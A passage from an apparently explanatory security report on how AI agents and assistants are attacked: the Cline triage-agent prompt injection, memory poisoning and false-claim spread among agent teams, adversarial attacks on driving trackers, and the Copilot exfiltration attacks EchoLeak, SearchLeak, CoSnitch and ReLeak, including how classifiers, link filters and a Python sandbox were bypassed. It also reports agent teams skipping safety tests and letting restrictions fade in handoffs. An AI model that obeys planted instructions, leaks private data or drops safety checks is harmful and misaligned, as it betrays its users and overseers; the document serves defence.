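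An ordinary check at any boundary in this chain would have stopped the attack or made it much harder. Most of the checks below come from Khan's advice or Cline's later fixes, and the last comes from StepSecurity.

| Boundary | Misplaced trust | Ordinary check |
|---|---|---|
| Public issue to triage agent | Text from any GitHub user | Let the agent read files and answer issues, but not run other commands |
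| Triage job to nightly build | Files in a cache that both jobs could change | Build releases without the shared cache |
| Nightly build to publishing credentials | A test build whose credentials also worked for the main product | Publish test versions under a separate name and account |
| Credentials to npm | Anyone who held the token | Test that a revoked token no longer works, and publish only through the official build system |
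| npm to developers' machines | The newest version of a program | Wait two days before installing a new release |

Only the first of these checks relates to AI. Cline's post-mortem says giving a model such access to commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A shell is the program that runs typed commands.

The waiting period also delays urgent repairs, and it works only if someone else, not necessarily a victim, notices the problem in the meantime. StepSecurity's automatic monitoring raised the alarm in minutes, and Likhith writes that researchers detect most attacks of this kind within a day.

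### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Developers had to deal with hostile database queries long before language models wrote any. Suppose a job website has a search box for cities and joins whatever the visitor types directly to the text of an SQL query. A visitor can then type something that the database treats as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, has been around for nearly 30 years.

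The standard fix is a parameterised query. The developer writes a query with a placeholder, such as `SELECT title FROM jobs WHERE city = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it processes the text, so whatever the visitor types can only fill the placeholder as a city name to search for.

When a website joins a visitor's text to a developer's database query, the database interprets both as one command, so the visitor's text can change the command's structure. With a parameterised query, the database interprets the developer's query alone and then inserts the visitor's text as a value, so the text cannot change the structure. A language model processes the developer's prompt and outside data as one joined input, like the unsafe query, and current models have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

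David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that this difference makes the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues call the mixing of instructions and data in language models "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. David C accepts that the two look alike, but worries that people who know how to fix SQL injection will expect to find a fix for prompt injection too. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find one.

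David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Cline's triage agent fits the description well. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful.

A filter that blocks 99% of injection attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of succeeding at least once, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this. But failures also leave traces, so David C recommends recording failed tool calls and responding to them. A correctly used parameterised query prevents the attacker from changing the command's structure,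 however many times they try.

Future models might separate instructions from data, and the small models with separate input streams described earlier are a step towards this. David C's argument is therefore strongest as advice about models that developers can use now. David C also fears that adding language models to most applications will cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, this time without an equally good fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and became rare once better defaults spread.

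Parameterised queries don't fully protect applications like Pedro and colleagues' job website either, because they protect a command that the developer wrote, and in those applications the model writes the command. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output, but they work best when the model supplies only values, such as a city name.

### Limiting what output can trigger

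If developers can't guarantee what a model will output, they can still control what happens to that output. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications to assume that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people have access to it. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Cline's agent could not have run commands while reading a stranger's issue, because the stranger was not allowed to run them.

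Developers should also validate model output as they would text from an unknown user. The right check depends on the program that receives the output. Software can reject a database query that does anything except read from approved tables, and a website can encode an answer before displaying it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into queries, recommends read-only access, checks on generated queries and a sandbox for any Python code. It also recommends letting users in areas such as finance and healthcare review and override queries.

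The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre goes further, advising developers never to run a model's output automatically and not to run generated SQL directly. This advice is sensible for commands that can change an operating system. But applying it strictly to databases would remove much of the convenience of asking questions in plain English, since most users can't judge whether an SQL query is safe.

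Validation can miss a harmful query because the query can be well formed. A request for everyone's salary may look the same whether it comes from the payroll manager or a curious colleague. Permissions have to determine whether the request is allowed, and they need to depend on who is logged in, not on what the model has read about the user.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful effects. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably guarantee this, so they describe designs that give up some usefulness.

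One design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, which can include prewritten database queries with placeholders. This restores most of the protection that parameterised queries give an ordinary website. However, users can't ask questions the developer didn't anticipate, and answering such questions is often the reason for using a model.

Another design makes the agent choose its actions before it reads any outside data. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, it first commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add an action or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email contains.

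A model can also examine untrusted files one at a time and return only "yes" or "no". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects invoices for an accounting department. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't make the agent search for other files and send them to an attacker.

Cline could have built its triage agent in a similar way, with a model that picked a label from a short list and ordinary software that attached it to the issue. A planted instruction could then have caused at most a wrong label. But the agent could not have investigated bugs or written replies, which was much of its purpose. Cline instead removed its AI triage, and plans to give any future automation read-only access and no shell.

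## Wrong results passed down a pipeline: driving software and teams of agents

A harmful command does damage when a program runs it, but a false intermediate result, such as a wrong label or position, does harm only if it survives the later steps of the pipeline. Engineers added some of those steps to remove errors. Research on driving software has shown most precisely how a false result can survive them and do harm.

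### How a tracker remembers a mistake

The object detector in a car's driving software usually processes each camera image separately, and it sometimes misses a car for a frame or two or reports one that isn't there. So a second program, the tracker, links the detector's boxes from successive frames into tracks, each with a position and a speed. The planning software uses these tracks, not the images, to decide when to brake.

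*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined how an attacker could make a detection error affect the tracker's output. A typical tracker creates a track once the detector has found an object in several frames in a row, and deletes it after a longer run of misses. At 30 frames a second, the recommended settings are 6 detections (a fifth of a second) and 60 misses (two seconds), so an error that lasts one frame can't create or delete a car's track.

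An attacker who only hides a car from the detector has to keep it hidden for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues estimate that this requires a success rate of over 98% per frame, which no attack had come close to. Even an attack with a 98% rate would usually fail, because if each frame were independent, the chance of hiding the car in all 60 would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

Corrupting a track is easier than deleting it. Before each new frame, the tracker uses each object's last position and speed to predict where it will be. It then matches each new box to the track whose predicted position it overlaps, and uses the box to update that track. Suppose the detector places a parked car slightly too close to the middle of the road for one frame. The false box still overlaps the prediction, so the tracker matches it to the same car and calculates that the car is moving into the road.

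In the next frame the detector is right again, but the tracker now predicts a position further into the road. If the correct box no longer overlaps that prediction enough, the tracker treats the detection as a new object. The old track keeps its false speed and continues across the road until the tracker has counted 60 misses. At 30 frames per second, the error lasts 2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 22 metres.

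The passing car may brake hard for this ghost and be hit from behind. The same method can make a car ahead seem to drift out of the lane. The tracker then has no track for the real car until the detector has found it six times, which takes a fifth of a second. In both cases, the rules that protect the tracker against brief mistakes prolong the error the attacker caused.

### What the tests measured

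Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 short, digitally altered driving videos. They counted it as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real object to any existing track when the attack stopped. On average, they had to fool the detector for only two or three frames in a row. With three frames, the attack succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the object from the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time.

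Those figures assume that the attacker can make the detector draw the right false box, which later researchers found difficult. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2019 attack on the tracker from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The attack succeeded in 8.3% of tests with one detector and 24.8% with three others. Most attempts failed because the attack tended to delete the box, leave it where it was or create several. They then developed a more reliable version and tested it in three ways.

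| Test | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video, altered digitally | The tracker lost the real object | 98.1% |
| Printed patch on a real car, 40 video clips | The tracker lost the real object | 77.5% |
| Apollo in a driving simulator, 160 runs | A collision or needless emergency stop | 81.3% |

The simulator runs seem to have started with tracks that the printed patch had already corrupted. If so, the whole attack's chance of success would be nearer 63% (0.775 × 0.813). This is still high, but the attacker needed detailed knowledge of the detector, and the system relied on cameras alone. Ma and colleagues did not test a self-driving car on the road.

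Success against a detector is weak evidence that an attack would be dangerous on the road. Many cars have radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as well as cameras, so a car the camera misses may still appear in the lidar's detections. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, found that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or positioning had been tested against a system that combined sensors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) retested three earlier attacks that hide objects such as stop signs, adding tracking, planning and control, and identified limitations that kept the attacks from reliably changing how the car drove.

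Later steps can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a laser to create a false car in the lidar data. Faking a car close enough to cause hard braking is difficult with current equipment, and a more distant false car is no immediate threat. But the tracker can turn a flickering false car into a steady one, and the software that predicts other drivers' movements can extend its path until it crosses the victim's path. The planner may then brake to avoid the predicted collision.

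### Four conditions that help errors survive

An error is more likely to survive the next step if that step can't see the original input. A planner that receives only "car, moving left" can't check the image to see that the car is parked. But giving a later step the original input helps only if the step uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 90% of one system's failed runs, there was evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. Across all 95 failures, the error typically passed through five recorded steps before its effects were visible.

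Errors also survive when a step passes on its conclusion without its confidence level. A detector may have only 55% confidence that a sign shows a speed limit, but if it passes on just the label, the next step can't distinguish this from a certain answer. Agents lose similar information when they summarize. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gave agents a firm restriction, such as having to stop work because an approval was missing, and changed how the handoff described it. A second model, acting as an auditor, found that the restriction had weakened or disappeared in 28.3% of 120 handoffs that emphasized a deadline, and in none of 120 cases where the next agent received the restriction directly.

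Passing on confidence scores protects better against accidents than against attackers, who can make a model produce wrong outputs with high confidence. One of the trackers that Ma and colleagues tested gives less weight to detections with low confidence scores. The attack still succeeded against it 97.5% of the time, almost as often as against the others.

The third condition is stored information, which lets an error outlast its cause. Examples are the tracker's false speed and the cache that two jobs shared in the Cline incident. Storage can also protect a system. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), many commercial cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide the sign, an attacker has to fool the detector for as long as it could register the sign. But the same memory could preserve a false sign that the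 detector reported only briefly.

Finally, a check can miss an error if it fails on the same inputs as the step it checks. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a traffic cone shaped to prevent detection by both sensors. In a simulator, Apollo hit the cone in all 100 runs, although it always stopped for an ordinary one. Because the two sensors work on different physical principles, engineers could reasonably expect one to detect what the other missed. There is much less reason to expect different mistakes from two agents that run on the same language model.

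### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a pipeline has n steps, each introduces an error with probability p, and a check after each step catches a share c of the errors. If the errors are independent and any uncaught error spoils the final result, the probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ.

With ten steps, a 2% error rate at each step and no checks, the probability P of at least one uncaught error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a check at each step catches nine errors in ten, the uncaught error rate per step falls to 0.2% and P falls to 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, roughly the error rate of a single unchecked step.

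The benefit of adding more checks depends on whether they miss different errors. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same errors.

The assumption of independence fails against a deliberate attacker, who chooses the input. If 2% of ordinary inputs get an error through the whole pipeline, an attacker who can test a copy of it needs about 50 random attempts on average to find one to reuse. The traffic cone's designers searched for a shape that made the camera and lidar fail together, rather than relying on chance.

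### False messages in teams of agents

Developers sometimes divide a task among several language-model agents, for example one that plans, several that write code and one that reviews it. Each agent reads some of the others' messages, so it can repeat a false statement from another agent.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave the agent that started each task instructions containing one false claim, a believable but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six widely used agent frameworks, the claim spread to every agent, even in some teams with a reviewer.

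The researchers fitted a model of contagion to these results. In each round, an agent has probability β of adopting the claim from each colleague who holds it, and an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. With k such colleagues, the chance of adopting it is 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. In teams where everyone could message everyone, β was 0.37, so an agent that heard the claim from three colleagues had a 1 − 0.63³ chance of adopting it, or about 75%. The fitted δ was never above 2.5%, so agents hardly ever abandoned the claim on their own.

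In teams with a central manager, a false claim that started with the manager reached every agent in both frameworks tested. When it started with an ordinary worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the manager repeated it.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that errors become harder to correct with time, but their evidence is weak. They counted the rounds in which agents had used the false claim before a correction arrived, and this number would rise with delay even if the error were no harder to correct.

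The claim's spread to every agent also depended on its starting in trusted instructions. When the researchers sent plain false claims as ordinary messages, few reached the final result in almost every setting. When they made the same kind of claim look more credible, success rose to between 77% and 100% in five frameworks and between 32% and 52% in the sixth. Whether agents accepted a false claim therefore depended heavily on how it was presented.

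An error does much more damage when every agent reads it directly. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested teams built from three language models on questions that require facts from several documents. Depending on the model, a factual error in material shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the other agents still had the correct facts. An attacker would gain more by corrupting a web page that the whole team reads than by misleading one worker, and misleading a manager agent whose messages go to everyone would be almost as useful as corrupting the page.

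### False memories

Many agents also save notes to a long-term memory during one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. An agent could read a false bank account number in an email, save it with a supplier's details and use it weeks later to pay a bill. By then, the email would no longer be in the agent's context, and the number would look like established information. A false note can stay in memory until somebody deletes it, much longer than the two seconds for which a tracker keeps its ghost car.

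*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on the memories of two agents and found an average success rate of about 50%. The agents retrieved notes without checking where they had come from, and existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that agents routinely save results from their tools, including false ones. An attacker may therefore not need to make the agent save anything unusual.

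Success rates measured on agents with a nearly empty memory exaggerate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about health records. Under ideal conditions, an earlier attack had planted its notes more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's later behaviour 70% of the time. It became far less effective when the memory already held genuine notes, probably because the agent often retrieved those instead. A new agent, or one asked about an unfamiliar subject, may be easier to mislead than one with a long history.

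Filtering memories is difficult because a false fact can look just like a true one. In the health-record study, a strict filter could reject every new note, while a lenient one missed subtle attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made when a note is saved worked much less well once attacks went beyond directly corrupting a note. Another proposed defence compares the reasoning recorded in several memories to find one that disagrees. *When Agents Remember Too Much* notes that this can't work for a memory that contains only facts, such as an account number, because it has no reasoning to compare.

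### When later agents correct errors

Errors don't always spread. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can adopt a colleague's error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the sender is wrong with probability r, the receiver adopts a share a of the errors, and it spoils a share b of the correct answers, then the receiver's error rate is

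ra + (1 − r)b.

For example, suppose the first agent is wrong 10% of the time and the second corrects 40% of those errors, so a = 0.6. If the second agent also spoils 3% of the correct answers, the final error rate is 6% + 2.7% = 8.7%, slightly better than the first agent alone. If it spoils 5%, the rate is 10.5%, which is worse than the first agent alone, because most of the answers the second agent receives are already right and it spoils more of them than it corrects.

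*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) followed individual claims through chains of agents and found that false claims became worse in only 7.3% of handoffs. Unchanged false claims accounted for 24.7% of cases at the first handoff and 17.9% at the second. Some of the improvement came from agents deleting false claims instead of correcting them, and the agents also removed or distorted some true claims.

Xie and colleagues saw near-total spread, but of a different kind of error. The errors in the chains were mostly the models' own mistakes, which a later agent can sometimes recognize from general knowledge or the surrounding text. But it can't tell from general knowledge whether a company has moved its data. A chatbot has the same difficulty with an invented news event that no reputable website has covered.

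Checking early helps, because agents may reword an error until it is hard to recognize. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 errors through four stages of a pipeline. A checker could detect at least 97% of them at the first stage but only about 76% at the last. At the first handoff, 37 errors became undetectable and stayed that way, and 31 more did so at the second.

### Teams that check less

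An attacker's false message is more likely to survive in a team where nobody tests the finished work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, with no attacker involved. Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided the task into eight parts.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

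Teams of agents usually caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did. The share fell by 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but by only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the others lost 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave on another.

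Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They used another model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete software, found that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was much weaker for the news recommender.

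The sepsis teams made their own poor decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle a planted error. It does suggest that adding agents can reduce checking even when every agent is competent and cooperative. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) likewise reports that teams had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent on the same tasks. It also reports that teams with a verification step contained errors better than agents working independently.

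### Which remedies worked

Xie and colleagues planted false claims and compared their own defence with two existing tools and with asking agents to review their own messages. Self-review did little against the false claims. Their defence splits every message into individual claims and compares each with claims it has already confirmed. It can look up uncertain claims, and it returns contradicted ones to the sender for correction. The least resource-intensive version labels uncertain claims as unverified instead of looking them up.

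| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Usable result free of the claim | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| A guard checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard checks which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim checking, cheapest version | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, strictest version | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

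The two guards look effective in the first column of results mostly because they stopped the team from finishing. Claim checking let the work continue but took considerably more computation. The system also had to block the false claims it detected. With detection but no blocking, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

A team's structure also affects how well it copes with a faulty member. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent supervised others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. In the best case reported, letting agents challenge each other's output and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. The researchers inserted these errors into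 individual messages, where an inspector had a fair chance of seeing them.

Srinivasan and colleagues found review less reliable, even when they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably help either. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating what the finished system had to do to be safe, and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. Together these changes brought most teams close to the results of a single agent, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news recommender. That programmer mainly restored testing and repair, while the document seems to have made the other agents more cautious.

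Developers can also focus on the agent that most needs help. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent in a team responds to errors and used this to predict where a fault had begun. In new tests, their method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that only looked for unusual changes in each agent. Giving retrieved evidence to one agent chosen this way raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving the team no evidence, and used 16% more tokens.

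Putting one agent in charge of safety may have a drawback when there is an attacker. The false claims Xie and colleagues studied spread furthest when they began with the agent everyone listened to, and a safety lead with access to every file would be in a similar position. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test what happens when someone deceives the lead. Until someone tests this, it would be sensible to have the lead test the finished software on real data instead of relying on the other agents' reports.

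## Private data leaked by an assistant: Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant can do harm even with accurate information, by sending it to the wrong person. Security researchers have made Microsoft's Copilot assistants do this several times since 2025. Microsoft fixed each flaw, and researchers then found another.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching their email, files, chats and internal websites. Only people inside an organization can use it, and it can read whatever the person asking can read. An outsider can't ask it for secrets directly, so they need exfiltration, which means moving data to a place they can read.

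### How EchoLeak worked

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a way to do this with a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack, which has the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. It had four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions that Copilot will follow, and the employee doesn't have to open it.
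2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, such as how much leave new staff get. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine company documents.
3. Copilot follows the planted instructions. It picks out sensitive information from its context and puts it in its answer, inside the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image. The request passes through a Microsoft service to the attacker's server, which records the address and the information in it.

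The last step works because a web server receives the full address of every image that a browser requests from it. If an address ends in "budget-is-4-million", the server's owner learns the budget, even if no such image exists. The employee might notice only a broken image.

"Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click anything the attacker sent. But they have to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot has to retrieve the email in response. Ravia's team made this more likely by covering several common workplace topics in one message, but Ravia gives no success rate. The question also limited what the attacker could get. Copilot could leak anything in its context, including the earlier conversation, but a question about employee leave would usually bring in less valuable documents than one about a planned merger.

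Microsoft's existing safeguards against this kind of attack included a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and restrictions on where the browser could load images from. The researchers got past all of them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited it. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first known case of attackers' instructions causing concrete data theft in a working AI product, though the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests.

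Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for what went wrong in the third step, where text from outside the organization directed the use of data from inside it. Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad to suggest a defence, and compares it with the buffer overflow, an old family of memory flaws, where engineers built an effective protection once they had singled out one type. Aim sold a product to detect scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term. But the idea is useful because it concerns where data goes, whereas a filter for suspicious wording has to judge whether a sentence in an email is an attack, which is difficult because ordinary emails often contain instructions too.

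### SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak

SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, required the victim to click just one link, sent by the attacker. The link led to Copilot's search page, at a genuine Microsoft address, and contained a request that Copilot carried out as if the victim had typed it. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a test in which Copilot found an email and put its title in an image address, which Bing then passed on to an outside server. An email's title alone can be valuable, because some services put sign-in codes there. This attack also had to get round safeguards.

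Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies SearchLeak as command injection, a failure to neutralize "special elements" in a command. This classification suggests the comparison with SQL injection that David C warned about, but an ordinary English sentence has no special elements for software to neutralize. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but The Next Web explains that its numerical score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click.

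CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, not Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to UNU's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out*. Users can connect this free consumer assistant to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), one click on a link again made Copilot carry out an attacker's request. Copilot then sent out the results by fetching a web page whose address contained them. In one test, it retrieved an email with a password in plain text.

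CoSnitch also included a way to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory through a web page that the user asked it to summarize. The user can delete these instructions in the memory settings, but few people would know to look there. Varonis says the instructions remain even after the user changes their password, but it overstates their permanence when it describes them as "persisting forever".

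On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each also began with an email containing planted instructions, but they differed in how the data got out.

One used an image and Bing, much as SearchLeak had, but required no click. Another made Copilot create a document, such as a Word file or PDF, containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's background software then followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the data leaked between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

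The remaining attack used Copilot's ability to run Python code in a sandbox. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft's documentation describes the sandbox as blocking outgoing network traffic. The researchers bypassed that restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date of Microsoft's fix for each attack.

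| Flaw | Finder | What the user had to do | Way out | Fixed | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs | Ask Copilot a question | Image request through a Microsoft service | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | Click a link | Image request through Bing | June 2026 | None recorded |
| CoSnitch | Varonis | Click a link | Copilot fetched a web page | August 18, 2026 | None seen by Varonis |
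| ReLeak, images | Cato AI Labs | Ask Copilot a question | Image request through Bing | November 15, 2026 | None known to the finder |
| ReLeak, documents | Cato AI Labs | Ask Copilot a question | Background software followed a link | November 11, 2026 | None known to the finder |
| ReLeak, code | Cato AI Labs | Ask Copilot a question | Code contacted an outside server | September 17, 2026 | None known to the finder |

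The evidence in the last column varies in strength. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak carries some weight because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services, where Microsoft could have searched for suspicious requests. For SearchLeak, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which records no exploitation. Varonis and Cato can see much less of what happens on other companies' systems. Still, Microsoft had fixed every flaw by the time its finder published the details, so a criminal would have had to discover it independently to exploit it.

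Finding such flaws may be getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers found the ReLeak flaws with help from AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests under the researchers' direction. Microsoft could use agents the same way before it releases a feature, and attackers could do so afterwards.

### Three conditions for a leak

All these attacks needed an assistant with access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any of the three is missing, the attacker can't steal private data this way. For example, if the assistant can't send data out, the attacker can only use it to mislead its user.

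In SearchLeak and the one-click part of CoSnitch, the untrusted text was in the link rather than in a document, so a company that stopped Copilot from reading outside email would still have been exposed.

The ways an assistant can send data out are the hardest to recognize. When Aim found EchoLeak, Copilot could send data out by displaying images, because a browser requests images automatically. Reddy and Gujral note that it couldn't send emails on its own, so someone listing its abilities might have concluded that it had no way to send data out. In ReLeak, its abilities to write files and run code each provided another channel, although Microsoft presumably added them to make Copilot more useful.

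These channels multiply the number of possible attacks. If an assistant has 3 ways for untrusted text to enter and 4 ways for data to leave, there are up to 3 × 4 = 12 paths. Closing one way out removes 3 of them, but if a new feature later adds another, the total returns to 12.

Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. Varonis also found a flaw it calls RovoBlast, which made Atlassian's assistant Rovo leak data after a single click. Rovo can have access to a company's project records, documents and messages, so this case appears to meet all three conditions.

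In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a ChatGPT flaw that let an attacker's email make the research agent send out information from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so nothing unusual passed through the victim's computer. An earlier fault in a software library, in March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. That leak was not an attack of this kind, because nobody had planted any text and it didn't depend on what the model wrote.

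Grok's best-known leak of conversations doesn't fit either. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations because Grok's "share" button created public web pages. Many users had probably meant to show a conversation to one friend. A clear warning beside the button might have helped them, but defences against prompt injection would not have.

### Hidden instructions as a target

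Some attackers want the developer's instructions rather than a user's data. OWASP calls a leak of these instructions hidden context exposure. Hidden context also includes tool descriptions, notes in the model's memory and anything else that an application gives the model without showing the user.

The three conditions don't apply here, because the attacker is often the user. They don't need a planted document or a way to send data out, since the answer appears on their own screen. In February 2023, for example, a student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney.

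Leaking a chatbot's instructions is often harmless. Some developers publish theirs, as xAI did with Grok's. A leak becomes serious if the instructions contain a password, or if the developer relies on them to control access. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot, "Give refunds over $500 only to customers who mention the code WINTER". Anyone who extracts that sentence can use the code. OWASP therefore advises developers not to treat instructions as secret, and to enforce permissions in ordinary software.

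An attacker can also use hidden information to prepare a different attack. Varonis' researchers found part of CoSnitch by questioning Copilot about its safeguards. While explaining why the attack would not work, Copilot mentioned an undocumented feature, which the researchers then used. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* speculates that Microsoft fixed the flaw by telling Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That alone would be a weak fix, because anyone who already knew about the feature could still use it.

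It can be hard to tell whether a model has revealed its real instructions or made up something plausible. Asking again in a new conversation helps, since real instructions should come back in nearly the same words. But made-up output can recur too, as the nonexistent software packages did. Varonis had better evidence because its researchers tried the feature and it worked.

### Detecting a leak in a running system

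A company can look for leaks by logging the requests its assistant sends. The logs are most useful after a leak, when investigators need to know what data left and when. They are less reliable for detecting a leak as it happens. In CoSnitch, the request that contained stolen data looked like any other request Copilot makes when it summarizes a web page. In the other attacks, most of the requests went to or came from Microsoft's own services. A customer can't log traffic between two of Microsoft's servers, so it would have had to rely on Microsoft to notice ReLeak's document attack.

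Leaks are also rare compared with ordinary requests, so even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 outgoing requests a day, one of which is a leak. A detector that catches every leak and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests would raise about 101 alarms a day, only one of them real. Taler suggests a narrower search for links to Copilot that contain unusual instructions. That would have helped against SearchLeak but not against an attack by email.

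Planted marker records produce far fewer false alarms. A company could add a fake customer to its database, with an email address that nobody else uses. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has probably taken the record. The company could also plant a fake password that sets off an alarm when anyone tries to log in with it. Researchers plant similar records, called canaries, in training data to test whether a model has memorized it.

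Markers miss any theft that doesn't include one. If m of a company's N records are markers and an attacker takes k records at random, the chance of taking at least one marker is about

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

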